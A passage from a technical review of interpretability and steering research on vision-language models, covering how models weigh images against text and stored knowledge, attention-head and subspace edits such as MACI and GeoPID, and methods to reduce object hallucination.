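$$A_{\text{image}} \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{image}} \ \text{in visual heads}, \qquad A_{\text{text}} \leftarrow (1+\lambda)\,A_{\text{text}} \ \text{in stored-knowledge heads}$$

A positive $\lambda$ favours stored knowledge over the picture, and a negative one does the reverse. With $\lambda$ between −3 and 3, the share of items on which LLaVA-NeXT favoured the stored word rose from 27% to 74% with a positive $\lambda$ and fell to 16% with a negative one. In Gemma 3, the share rose from 18% to 83%. The same edit on 100 random heads made no substantial difference. A stricter control would match the chosen heads on layer and on attention to the image, because random heads come from all layers and mostly attend little to the image.

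The edit is also stronger than "increase" and "decrease" suggest. At $\lambda = 3$, the image weights in the visual heads are multiplied by −2, so those heads subtract image information instead of passing on less of it. The accuracy figures compare only two words, so a model that ranks "moon" above "sun" might still output something else. At this strength, the stored word's average rank in LLaVA-NeXT's whole vocabulary dropped from 3 to 31. Captions remained readable at $\lambda = 3$, though their content changed, and at $\lambda = 10$ they often broke down into repeated fragments.

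Ortu and colleagues tested whether the visual heads carry all the image information by setting these heads' attention to the image to zero and running POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Accuracy stayed at 84% for Gemma 3 and 87% for LLaVA-NeXT, whereas removing the picture reduced it to 50%, which is chance. They conclude that the models use these heads specifically for conflicts. Another possible explanation is that many other heads can supply enough information to tell whether an object is present. The test also used only half of the edit, at $\lambda = 1$, so it doesn't show that the full edit at $\lambda = 3$ is harmless.

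The evidence that the heads matter beyond one dataset is stronger. Ortu and colleagues repeated the search on photographs of objects in the wrong colour. They found 13 of the same 20 visual heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 in Gemma 3. In each model, they also found 10 of the same 20 stored-knowledge heads. Two random sets of 20 from LLaVA-NeXT's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average.

### Whether the image wins by default

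In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) argue that models follow the picture by default and need a few specific heads to answer from stored knowledge. They use the recoloured objects from *Pixels Versus Priors*, such as the blue strawberry, and ask what colour the strawberry is "here" or what colour strawberries "usually" are. With ordinary pictures, five models from the Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma families answered the "usually" question correctly 92 to 96% of the time. With recoloured pictures, accuracy fell to between 18 and 56%, because the models tended to give the colour shown in the picture.

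To find the heads, they used only recoloured items on which the model answered both questions correctly. They copied the output of one head at a time between the "here" run and the "usually" run, and selected the heads whose copied output moved the answer strongly towards that of the run it came from. Zeroing all the selected heads together changed 68 to 96% of the "usually" answers to the visible colour, but at most 7.5% of the "here" answers to the stored colour.

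As in *Pixels Versus Priors*, the change of question may explain part of the effect, because some selected heads may carry the word "usually" to the answer position. Without them, the model would answer as though the question were about this particular strawberry. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge this and run a second search that keeps the question fixed and switches between the original and recoloured pictures. The table shows how often zeroing each set of heads changed an answer to the competing colour.

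| Model | Heads found by changing the question: "usually" answers changed | "Here" answers changed | Heads found by changing the picture: "usually" answers changed | "Here" answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 95.9% | 0.8% | 35.7% | 17.4% |
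| PaliGemma-10B | 88.7% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 1.8% |

In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the heads from the second search mainly affected answers about the picture. Visual answers in these models therefore depend on some heads, and the asymmetry in the first search is partly due to how that search selected heads. Neither search found a set of heads whose removal eliminated most visual answers, so the claim that visual answers are harder to disrupt is better supported than the claim that they are the default. They may be harder to disrupt because more heads carry the visible colour.

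The selected heads also appear to do different jobs. A few late heads write the visible colour directly, placing it among the 20 most favoured words in over 80% of examples. Most of the others almost never do this, but removing them can still change the answer. Lietzow and colleagues call these routing heads because they seem to control what later components retrieve. The logit lens search used by Ortu and colleagues would tend to miss them, since it selects heads by the words they write. Routing also differs between models. Under the "usually" question, the selected heads in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT shift attention from the image to the text, but in PaliGemma their attention barely changes and only the content of the attended vectors changes. Editing attention weights may therefore be less suitable for PaliGemma.

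The number of heads that matter also varies by model. Zeroing a single head in PaliGemma-3B changed 58.7% of the "usually" answers, while the most effective single head in Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed only 9.4%. A new search on 17 to 33 items per model, with other kinds of strange picture, found at least 83% of the original heads in every model. Zeroing the heads from this search changed 38 to 59% of answers based on stored knowledge and 4 to 14% of those based on the picture. In both experiments, the "here" questions are only a narrow check for side effects, because they use the same pictures.

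### Why the studies disagree about which source wins

*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* reports opposite preferences in two models on CLEVR-CONFLICT, a dataset of images that contradict a text statement. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image on 9.2% of items and Qwen2.5-VL on 80.7%. The task and the type of conflict were the same for both, so the difference comes from the models. LLaVA-NeXT-7B and the Qwen2.5-VL models differed in the same way on MC2.

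Whether a model favours the image also depends on what the image conflicts with. In Ortu and colleagues' experiment, LLaVA-NeXT (another name for LLaVA-v1.6) favoured the picture over stored knowledge on 73% of items. The same family of models thus usually follows written text over an image, and an image over what it learned in training. Ortu and colleagues' choice of words probably raises the 73% somewhat, because they picked the visual word for its probability with the picture present and the stored word for its probability without it.

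However, a picture doesn't always override stored knowledge. On WhatIfVis, Li and colleagues' models tended to favour the image only for colour and size. Lietzow and colleagues' main experiment uses only colour, so "vision by default" may hold mostly for properties that a model can read directly from the picture.

In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) find that models tend to use information from the context about entities named in text, but stored facts about entities shown in images. They attribute this to models needing more layers to recognise an entity in an image, by which point it is too late to suppress their usual recall of stored facts. Chain-of-thought reasoning didn't appear to close the gap, though adding more visual information had some effect.

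The studies also differ on the role of the feed-forward networks. Ortu and colleagues found that editing the last three in LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma 3 had only marginal effects. On CLEVR-CONFLICT, replacing the feed-forward outputs in the layers where the model's answer becomes fixed flipped 73.3% of Qwen2.5-VL's text-based answers but only 23.4% of LLaVA's. Lietzow and colleagues also found larger effects in Qwen, where zeroing selected feed-forward outputs changed 74.0% of the "usually" answers in the 3-billion-parameter model and 28.8% in the 7-billion-parameter one. The model family seems to explain much of this disagreement, although the choice of layers may contribute. Editing only the attention heads would miss part of the mechanism in Qwen.

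For CLEVR-CONFLICT, the researchers also built an offset vector that can push answers towards either the image or the text, an example of how studying components can lead back to steering along a direction.

### Suppressing heads only when the sources conflict

Permanently suppressing a head may harm answers to ordinary questions. In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this with MACI, which suppresses heads only when it detects a conflict between the image and the text. They use questions with a false premise, such as one that assumes the picture contains an object that isn't there, and count an answer as a hallucination if it follows the premise.

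Each question has a version without the false premise. Jiang and colleagues copy one head's output at a time from the clean run into the conflict run and measure the hallucination advantage:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log p(\text{false answer}) - \log p(\text{true answer})$$

If the copy lowers $\mathcal{L}$, the head's original output was pushing the model towards the false premise, and the head is called a driving head. If the copy raises $\mathcal{L}$, the head is called a resisting head. Across five models, the total driving effect averaged 1.51 times the total resisting effect. Resistance was more concentrated, with the top five resisting heads accounting for 27.2% of the resisting effect and the top five driving heads for 14.0% of the driving effect.

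In every model, zeroing the driving heads reduced hallucinations on 500 new items, and zeroing the resisting heads increased them. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect, averaged over five random selections.

MACI averages the outputs of the resisting heads at the last prompt token and passes the result to a linear probe. If the probe's estimated probability of conflict exceeds a threshold, MACI zeroes the driving heads. Otherwise, it leaves the model unchanged. The table compares this with zeroing the driving heads on every question. Accuracy is measured on the versions of the questions without a false premise.

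| Model | Hallucinations, no edit | Driving heads always off | MACI | Accuracy, no edit | Accuracy, MACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% | 22.5% | 24.1% | 78.2% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% | 25.9% | 26.4% | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% | 22.4% | 26.2% | 71.9% | 70.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% | 42.9% | 46.8% | 73.5% | 68.8% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% | 66.1% | 67.6% | 63.4% | 56.9% |

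MACI keeps most of the reduction in hallucinations. The loss of accuracy is negligible in the two Qwen models, but it is 4.7 points in InternVL3 and 6.5 in LLaVA. An AI judge's ratings of answer quality also fell slightly in four of the five models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the probe sometimes raises false alarms, or that the driving heads in these models also do useful work. The main results don't include accuracy with the driving heads always off, so we can't tell from them how much harm the gate prevents.

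With the same probe and threshold, MACI reduced hallucinations by an average of 7.9 points on a second benchmark of false premises. Keeping the driving heads off throughout reduced hallucinations by 12.4 points. The heads therefore transferred better than the gate, which probably missed some of the new conflicts.

The way a conflict appears in the prompt affects the result here too. InternVL3-8B followed the false premise on 69.0% of these questions, but followed the contradictory passage on only 20.9% of MC2 items. A premise within the question may be harder to reject than a separate passage, because answering the question as asked requires accepting the premise. MACI relies on the picture being right, so it would be unsuitable for a misleading image.

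### Detecting a conflict and resolving it

Hua and colleagues' results suggest that models fail on conflicts between sources because they follow the wrong source after detecting the disagreement, rather than because they fail to detect it. On Pascal VOC, linear probes could recover both the image label and the caption label. In the last layers, the probes could also detect with close to 100% accuracy whether the two labels agreed, yet the models still made errors.

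*Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues, 2025) examines the two steps in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, using 5,600 pictures of a coloured shape, each with a caption that gives the wrong colour. Probes detected the conflict accurately from layer 10 onwards. Their accuracy couldn't come from memorised colours, because the training and test items used different ones. It also couldn't come from the number of colour words, because some items without a conflict mentioned a second colour for a different shape.

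Nguyen and colleagues compare attention patterns to separate detecting a conflict between image and caption from resolving it. Comparing items with and without a conflict shows which heads respond to the disagreement. Comparing conflict items answered from the image with those answered from the caption shows which heads' attention varies with the model's choice. The two sets of heads hardly overlapped. Both lay mainly after layer 15, and the differences linked to detection peaked earlier than those linked to resolution. The strength of the conflict signal alone doesn't determine the choice, because when the probe found a strong signal, the model might be undecided or strongly favour either source.

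This evidence is correlational, as Nguyen and colleagues say. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, comes closer to a causal test with the Stroop task, which requires naming the colour in which a colour word is printed. In InternVL 3.5 4B, Hu used sparse autoencoders to find a group of features in layers 24 and 25 whose activity varies with conflict between word and colour. Ablating them significantly increased errors when the two disagreed and had little effect when they matched. The model therefore uses these features to handle conflicts, but the test doesn't show whether they detect the disagreement or help to resolve it. A researcher could investigate this by editing the features and checking whether the answer changes while a probe for conflict gives the same result.

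Because detecting a conflict is separate from choosing a source, a gate like MACI's only has to detect the conflict, and a different component can then choose the source. Strengthening the conflict signal may also not improve answers, since a model can detect a conflict and still follow the wrong source.

### Conflicts in long reasoning

Most of these edits act at the last prompt token and affect short answers. In a long chain of reasoning, a conflict can arise at any step, and later steps may build on the wrong choice. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish an objective conflict, in which the sources contradict each other, from an effective conflict, in which the model relies on incompatible facts at a particular step. They collected over 7,500 chains from three models, with conflicts between images, text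 and stored knowledge. Effective conflicts appeared in 78 to 90% of the chains but made up only about 4 to 7% of the tokens.

A probe on hidden states identified these steps best in the middle-to-late layers. When scored on individual tokens, it missed 46.6% of the conflict tokens, and its miss rate was highest for conflicts between the image and stored knowledge. It did much better when Tang and colleagues took the highest score within each annotated stretch of conflict. But a detector running during generation wouldn't know where those stretches begin and end, so the token-level result better indicates how the probe would perform in live use.

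They compare steering with two other interventions. Visual contrastive decoding adjusts word scores by comparing predictions made with the original image and a distorted one, and probe-guided control favours next words that the probe associates with no conflict. The results varied widely:

- In Llama-3.2V-11B, contrastive decoding raised the conflict rate from 0.03 to 0.15 when image and text disagreed.
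- In R1-Onevision-7B, steering lowered the rate from 0.10 to 0.07 for conflicts between image and text, but raised it from 0.15 to 0.20 for conflicts between text and stored knowledge.
- Probe-guided control lowered R1-Onevision's rate for image and text from 0.10 to 0.02.

Probe-guided control selects words for their low conflict scores, so ratings of the content are better evidence of the method's value than those scores. An AI judge found about 30% fewer obvious errors when the method steered models towards the reliable source.

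All three interventions were better at steering models towards the source that the benchmark treats as reliable than towards the other. Tang and colleagues think this suggests that reinforcing a model's existing preference is easier than reversing it. But they define the directions by which source is correct, and a model may have preferred the wrong source on some items before the intervention. Sorting the items by the source each model originally followed would test their interpretation more directly.

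## Amplifying directions that images use and text does not

In *GEOPID*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for directions along which image tokens vary and text tokens mostly don't, and enlarge the image tokens' components along them. Contrasting instructions, activation swaps and head searches all start from a model choosing between two sources, but their method, GeoPID, starts from the tokens and needs no conflict items or contrasting instructions. They assume that vision-language models hold underused visual information, and that amplifying these directions will bring it into the answer.

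### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The "PID" in the name stands for partial information decomposition, a way of dividing up what two sources reveal about an answer. Suppose a friend sends a photograph of a bedroom with clothes all over the floor and the message "My bedroom, spotless as always". Both the photograph and the message show that the subject is a bedroom, so that information is redundant. The praise appears only in the text and the clothes only in the image, so both are unique information. The friend's sarcasm is synergistic information, because you need both sources to recognize it.

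In the standard theory, which *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out, the four parts are never negative and add up to the total information that the image $V$ and the text $T$ give about the answer $Y$:

$$I(V,T;Y) = R + U_v + U_t + S$$

GeoPID replaces these parts with regions of activation space. Kim and colleagues project the last input token's hidden state onto each region and measure how closely the similarity between two questions' projections tracks whether the questions have the same correct answer. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the synergy value alone was 2.2 to 3.6 times the total, depending on the type of question, so the values can't be read as parts of a total. One value can exceed the total because the measure rescales every projection to the same length, so a small component may track the answer more clearly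 than the whole vector does.

GeoPID also counts image directions at right angles to text as unique to vision. But image and text vectors can point in different directions and still share content, as Kachko and colleagues showed by matching photographs with class names. "Vision-unique" is therefore best read as a name for a region of the space, which may still contain content shared with text.

### Building the vision-unique subspace

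Kim and colleagues run a model on a batch of questions with pictures and collect the hidden states of the image tokens and the text tokens at a given layer. They apply PCA to each set and keep the 64 directions along which the states vary most, as a basis $B_v$ for images and a basis $B_t$ for text. They weight each question equally so that pictures with many tokens don't dominate.

They then compare the two subspaces using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on. A floor and a wall, for example, are two planes that meet in a line. Their first principal angle is 0 degrees, because both contain the line, and the second is 90 degrees. A singular value decomposition gives the cosines of all the angles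 at once:

$$B_v^\top B_t = U\,\mathrm{diag}(c_1,\dots,c_{64})\,W^\top$$

Image directions with a cosine above 0.7 count as shared. That is a loose requirement, since it admits directions up to 46 degrees apart.

The shared directions help to describe a model, but the edit doesn't use them. To find the vision-unique directions, Kim and colleagues go back to the image tokens $V$, stored as the rows of a matrix, and remove whatever lies in the text subspace:

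$$V_{\perp t} = V\,(I - B_t B_t^\top)$$

They apply PCA again to what remains and keep the top 32 directions. These form the matrix $G$.

For example, if the text subspace is the first of three axes, removing it from the image token $(4, 3, 1)$ leaves $(0, 3, 1)$. If image tokens vary most along the second axis after this removal, that axis is the vision-unique direction.

The procedure guarantees only that $G$ is at right angles to the 64 estimated text directions, in a space of several thousand dimensions, so $G$ may still overlap with weaker directions along which text tokens vary. Removing the text subspace may also remove visual content that the model was using, because attention can already have copied information from the picture into the text tokens that follow it.

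### The evidence for amplifying it

To find out when vision-unique components matter, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, an AI model from Anthropic, sort 11,372 questions into four types. In the first type, the text settles the answer, and in the second, it only suggests one. The third type requires looking at the picture, and the fourth requires combining the picture with a claim or description in the text. The sorting seems sound, since models given a blank image in place of a sample of science diagrams still answered 89.1% of the first type correctly, compared with 29.2% of the questions that require looking at the picture.

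On questions that need the picture, the vision-unique component in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's last token was stronger when the model answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. On questions where the text was enough or suggested the answer, the component was weaker when the model answered correctly. Kim and colleagues' significance test (p = 0.0002) compares correct answers on questions that need the picture with correct answers on questions that don't. It therefore establishes a difference between types of question, but doesn't establish that a stronger component separates right from wrong answers within a type.

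### The edit and its settings

The edit applies to every image token at one layer:

$$V \leftarrow V\,(I + \alpha\,GG^\top)$$

This applies the projection scaling described earlier to 32 directions together, which multiplies the vision-unique part of each token by $1+\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$, the token $(4, 3, 1)$ becomes $(4, 9, 1)$.

Kim and colleagues tested 22 models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters on 14 benchmarks. Fourteen of the models are Qwen2.5-VL or fine-tuned from it, which limits their variety. Building the subspace takes no labels, but for each of the 308 pairs of model and benchmark, they set aside 100 labelled questions to choose the layer and strength of the edit. The layer was between 30 and 80% of the way through the model, and the strength was one of six values from 1 to 12. They scored the edit on other questions, so the results can't have been inflated by fitting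 the settings to the test questions.

With these tuned settings, accuracy rose by an average of 7.63% relative to its starting value. Pooled accuracy rose from 70.3% to 75.4%.

Kim and colleagues also devised a fixed rule for choosing the settings from a model's geometry. If text-unique components clearly exceed vision-unique ones in the late layers, the edit is strong, with $\alpha$ set to 4 or 8 depending on how much the two subspaces share. Otherwise, $\alpha$ is 1 and the edit is made in a later layer. They reported a gain of 4.62%. The rule still depends on labels, because they chose its thresholds using the same 100 questions.

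The table compares GeoPID with four other methods that need no training. M3ID and visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adjust the model's output scores to favour tokens that depend on the image. VTI shifts activations, and DoLa contrasts the predictions of different layers.

| Method | Change in accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoPID | +4.92 points | 21.6% | 4.8% |
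| M3ID | +2.54 points | 21.2% | 5.6% |
| VCD | +1.65 points | 18.5% | 6.0% |
| VTI | −1.04 points | 9.2% | 4.6% |
| DoLa | −2.91 points | 18.9% | 11.8% |

GeoPID has the largest gain, though M3ID corrected almost as many wrong answers. The rates and gains are inconsistent if they describe one pool of questions. A model that starts at 74% accuracy, has 21.6% of its errors corrected and loses 4.8% of its correct answers should gain about 2 points, not 4.92. Both can be correct if the rates are averages over many combinations of model and benchmark, and the edit corrected the most where models were getting the most wrong.

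### Three models account for most of the average

That is what the results for individual models suggest. These are the average gains under the fixed rule:

| Model | Average gain over the benchmarks |
|---|---|
| ViGoRL-7B | 45.5 points |
| ViGoRL-3B | 23.6 points |
| ViGoRL-MCTS-3B | 21.9 points |
| Vision-R1-7B | 3.4 points |
| The other 18 models | 0.7 points |

The three ViGoRL models account for roughly 85% of the total gain, and the other 19 models gain an average of about 0.8 points. Even Vision-R1's average gain of 3.4 points comes mostly from one benchmark, on which it gained 51.7 points.

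With tuned settings, the same 19 models gained about 1.6 points on average. More than half of that gain came from two benchmarks, Rapidata-4o and GenAI-Bench, which ask the model to choose between two generated pictures. On the other 12 benchmarks, the average gain was about 0.8 points. Among the question types, those that combine picture and text improved most, by 9.6 points. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the edit helps the model put the two together, but 59% of these questions come from Rapidata-4o and GenAI-Bench, so the gain may have more to do with choosing between pictures than with combining pictures and text.

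Kim and colleagues also report that a model's geometry predicts how much it will gain. When they fit the predictor on nine tenths of the 308 combinations and tested it on the rest, the correlation was 0.80. If they split a model's benchmarks across different tenths, the predictor could have learned to recognise the ViGoRL models and predict large gains for them.

### A starting point below chance

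Sarch, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning*, trained the ViGoRL models to answer differently from the others, by writing out a chain of reasoning in which each step refers to particular coordinates in the image. Kim and colleagues took the answer option that the model scored highest, and did not score answers written after such a chain.

This way of scoring can fail badly when a model is likely to begin its answer with something other than a letter. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports small language models that chose whichever letter came first about 95% of the time, regardless of content. In one check, the models gave the four answer letters only 12 to 14% of the probability combined, because they favoured words that open a sentence. The highest-scoring letter may then reflect a slight bias toward a position or letter rather than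 the answer the model would have given.

Such a failure is likely for ViGoRL, given its result on Rapidata-4o. Each question in that benchmark has two options, so guessing would score about 50%. ViGoRL-MCTS-3B gained 91.2 points, so it must have started at 8.8% or lower. A model that only lacked visual information would score near 50%. To score far lower, a model has to choose the wrong option systematically, for instance by always choosing the first picture in a set where the second is nearly always correct. An edit that reversed this pattern would greatly raise the score without improving the model's vision.

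Kim and colleagues provide some evidence of such a habit. Among the models with strong text dominance, the most frequent option made up 72% of answers before the edit and 54% afterwards, while the most frequent correct option made up 39%. But random switching can't explain the improvement. When the edit changed a wrong answer on a question with at least three options, the new answer was correct 74.0% of the time, compared with the 34.1% expected from a random change.

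### Recovered vision or a repaired choice of answer

Questions that can be answered from the text alone help tell the two explanations apart, because extra visual information shouldn't be needed to answer them. Scores on these questions still rose by 3.5 points with tuned settings and 3.2 points under the fixed rule. Kim and colleagues then repeated the edit on 100 questions, again for the models with strong text dominance, once with a picture from another question and once with a blank picture.

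| What the question needs | Gain with the right picture | With another question's picture | With a blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | +22.6 | +17.7 | +1.3 |
| Text suggests an answer | +15.3 | +7.4 | 0.0 |
| Looking at the picture | +13.1 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| Picture and text together | +13.9 | −3.3 | +0.3 |

On the text-only questions, nearly four fifths of the gain remained when the model was given the wrong picture, so visual information about the question can't have caused that part. The edit must have helped the model use the text or its stored knowledge, perhaps by weakening a fixed preference for one option.

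The bottom two rows are the best evidence for the visual explanation. The gains there nearly disappear, or turn into losses, without the matching picture, so the edited models are using the picture to answer. But the same pattern would appear if the edit only corrected a bias in how the model chooses an answer. A model could recognize what is in the picture but have a bias towards option A that overrides that information. With the bias removed, it would answer visual questions correctly when the picture matches and incorrectly when it doesn't. The table therefore shows that visual information reaches the answer after the edit, but not whether amplifying that information is the reason.

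The case for recovered vision would be much stronger if most of the gain remained in two further tests. The first would let the ViGoRL models write their reasoning before answering, both with and without the edit. The second would apply the correction that *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses, which presents each question with its options in every rotated order and adds up each option's scores, so that any preference for an answer's position cancels out.

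The claim is easier to assess for the other 19 models because their results changed so little. A gain of 0.8 points is eight more correct answers per thousand. These models may already use most of the visual information that the 32 directions carry, or multiplying it may not be a good way to make them use more.

### What the random-subspace control shows

An appendix to *GEOPID* compares vision-unique directions with others on 15 combinations of model and benchmark, with the layer fixed and $\alpha$ at 1.

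| Directions amplified in the image tokens | Change in accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-unique | +0.47 points | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Shared with text | −1.67 points | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| Text-unique | −0.47 points | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| Outside the main image and text directions | −0.27 points | 7.5% | 4.6% |
| Random | +0.07 points | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Random, at right angles to text | +0.07 points | 0.6% | 0.2% |

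Vision-unique directions did best, but the random controls are weaker than they look because the edits differed in size, even though they all used the same $\alpha$. PCA picks the directions along which image tokens vary most, so doubling a token's components along them usually moves it a long way. In a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states, such as Qwen3-VL-8B, 32 random directions hold on average only 32/4,096 of a vector's squared length, or less than 1%. The random edits changed hardly any answers, right or wrong, as one would expect if they barely moved the tokens.

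A matched control would increase the strength of the random edit until it moved the tokens equally far. Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, matches edits by size in this way when comparing sets of features in image tokens. Small average gains also need a close look because many answers can change with little net benefit. In the same paper, doubling the features associated with recognising patterns in Qwen3-VL-8B changed 11.4% of the answers but raised test accuracy by only 0.37 points, so most of the changes brought no net improvement.

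The shared and text-unique directions are more informative as controls, because both changed a fair number of answers and lowered accuracy overall. This suggests that the choice of directions matters for a mild edit. The comparison doesn't cover the strong edits, with $\alpha$ at 4 or more, that the fixed rule gives to models with strong text dominance, so it doesn't rule out that a large random edit would also break a fixed preference for one option.

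A smaller subspace also seems to work better. Across 40 combinations, keeping 8 directions instead of 32 raised the gain by a median of 0.67 points. For ViGoRL-7B on three benchmarks, the best setting with 16 directions gained 29.7 points, while 64 directions at the same layer and strength gained 21.7. So some vision-unique directions probably don't carry useful information that the model was neglecting.

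### Why orthogonality protects only one layer

Kim and colleagues call the edit selective because it preserves everything orthogonal to the vision-unique subspace, including each image token's component in the estimated text subspace. This is exactly true at the edited layer, but no longer holds once the next layer processes the tokens.

The first reason is that many models normalise each hidden state, rescaling it before every attention and feed-forward block. *Angular Steering* (2025) lists Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 among those that use RMSNorm, which brings vectors to a common length before applying learned weights. The token $(4, 3, 1)$ has a length of 5.1, so its first coordinate is 78% of its length. After the edit, the token is $(4, 9, 1)$, with a length of 9.9, and the same coordinate is only 40% of its length. The next block therefore receives that coordinate at about half its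 former strength, even though the edit didn't change it. With $\alpha$ at 12, the coordinate would have roughly an eighth of its former strength.

Feed-forward networks also mix directions. Consider a neuron whose output is the first coordinate minus the second, or zero if the result is negative. Ignoring normalisation, it outputs 4 − 3 = 1 before the edit and 0 afterwards, since 4 − 9 is negative. The edit has removed a signal that depended partly on the text direction, even though it left the component along that direction unchanged.

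Attention then spreads the change to other tokens. The edit alters how well each image token's key matches the queries at later positions, and because attention weights add up to one, when an image token gains weight, other tokens, including words, lose some. The hidden states at text positions change as a result, and those changes can fall outside the vision-unique subspace. The edit could not affect the answer without this spread, because the answer forms at a text position.

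In text-only models, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether two directions are independent by ablating one and checking how strongly later layers still represent the other. It counts them as representationally independent only if removing either leaves the other unaffected throughout the network, which is a stricter condition than orthogonality. Orthogonality also depends on the inner product. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains that the theory behind independent steering assumes unrelated concepts are orthogonal under a special "causal" inner product, whereas GeoPID uses the ordinary dot product. A space also can't have more mutually perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. In two dimensions, for example, three independent concepts can't all be at right angles, so changing one must affect another.

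Orthogonality is still useful. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) studies a simplified model in which hidden states are sums of feature directions. It proves a bound on an edit's unintended effects, which are limited when the directions are nearly perpendicular. This result supports GeoPID's choice of directions as a sensible start, but it doesn't cover edits that multiply a component by up to 13 and then pass through many nonlinear layers.

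Consistent with this, models with weak text dominance got worse under strong edits at early layers, which is why the fixed rule gives them the mildest setting. Across six combinations of layer and strength, with $\alpha$ at 2 or 4, OpenVLThinker-7B lost an average of 2.5 points and Vision-R1-7B lost 3.0. Longer answers could suffer in ways that multiple-choice scores don't capture. For open-ended questions, Kim and colleagues show six examples, including one where "chihuahua" becomes "german shepherd", but report no measurements.

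### Training the change instead

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA Steering*, also edit only image tokens, but they learn the edit from data. Their method, MoReS, freezes the language model and trains a small linear transformation in every layer:

$$\mathrm{MoReS}(h) = W_{\text{up}}\big(\mathrm{Linear}(h) - W_{\text{down}}h\big)$$

$W_{\text{down}}$ extracts a few components of the image token $h$, the trained linear map computes new values for them, and $W_{\text{up}}$ converts the difference between the new and old values back to the full width. This resembles clamping, except that the target value depends on the token. The chosen components need not be unique to vision, because training selects whichever ones help the model answer the 665,000 examples in its instruction-tuning data.

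MoReS is a substitute for fine-tuning, whereas GeoPID adjusts a finished model, so their scores aren't comparable. In a model with about 3 billion parameters, the smallest version of MoReS trains 164,000 parameters, compared with 189 million for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains only a small share of a model's parameters. That version of MoReS averaged 56.9 over seven benchmarks, compared with 59.9 for LoRA and 61.5 for full fine-tuning. It was 7.6 points behind LoRA on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, but almost level with it on POPE's questions about whether an object is present.

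Bi and colleagues found that changing one component per token worked as well as changing eight, and that editing 1% of the image tokens generally worked better than editing all of them. On one set of questions about icons, accuracy was 84.0% with 1% of the tokens edited and 67.7% with all of them edited. GeoPID edits every image token, and Kim and colleagues don't test editing fewer.

MoReS and GeoPID edit only image tokens, so when a prompt contains no picture, the frozen language model runs exactly as it did before. This guarantee doesn't depend on angles. On two text-only tests, HellaSwag and MMLU, MoReS scored 1.4 and 1.7 points higher than LoRA, which changes the weights for every input. The guarantee doesn't hold when the prompt includes a picture, because attention carries the edited image information into the text.

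## Reducing descriptions of things that are not in the image

Vision-language models sometimes describe things that aren't in the picture, even when given an ordinary photograph and a plain request for a description. This error is called object hallucination. A common hypothesis is that the language prior causes part of it by making a word likely whether or not the picture supports it. Three methods from 2026 are based on this hypothesis. Two shrink the part of a hidden state attributed to the prior, and the third pushes hidden states to depend more on the image.

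### A backpack beside a motorcycle

*HulluEdit* (Lin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5 describes a photograph of a motorcycle next to a sign for White Mountain National Forest. The model describes the motorcycle, the sign and the trees, then adds a backpack on the ground that may hold supplies for a journey. There is no backpack in the photograph, but luggage fits the motorcycle trip that the description already suggests.

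POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, gives some evidence for the hypothesis. The absent objects it asks about can be anything in the random split, are common objects in the popular split, and often occur with objects in the picture in the adversarial split. Models do worse on the popular split than on the random split, and worst on the adversarial split. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024) attributes this to statistical bias and the language prior. But a model could also have learned from pictures that forks often appear with plates, so the association need not come from text.

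*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) uses pictures that contradict common sense to test whether models have the visual evidence for the correct answer. Drawing eight answers instead of one raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 15 to 22 percentage points. The paper concludes that the prior suppresses evidence the model already has. But extra attempts also produce more lucky guesses, so a comparison with a blank picture would make the conclusion safer.

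Two other benchmarks, CHAIR and AMBER, score descriptions. CHAIR compares the objects mentioned in a caption with the labelled objects in the photograph. CHAIRi is the percentage of object mentions that are wrong, and CHAIRs is the percentage of captions with at least one wrong object. AMBER also reports Cover, the percentage of the real objects that the description names. These scores contain some errors. For example, *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that CHAIR counts the colour "orange" as a hallucinated fruit.

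### MGAP: a prior subspace from prompts without a picture

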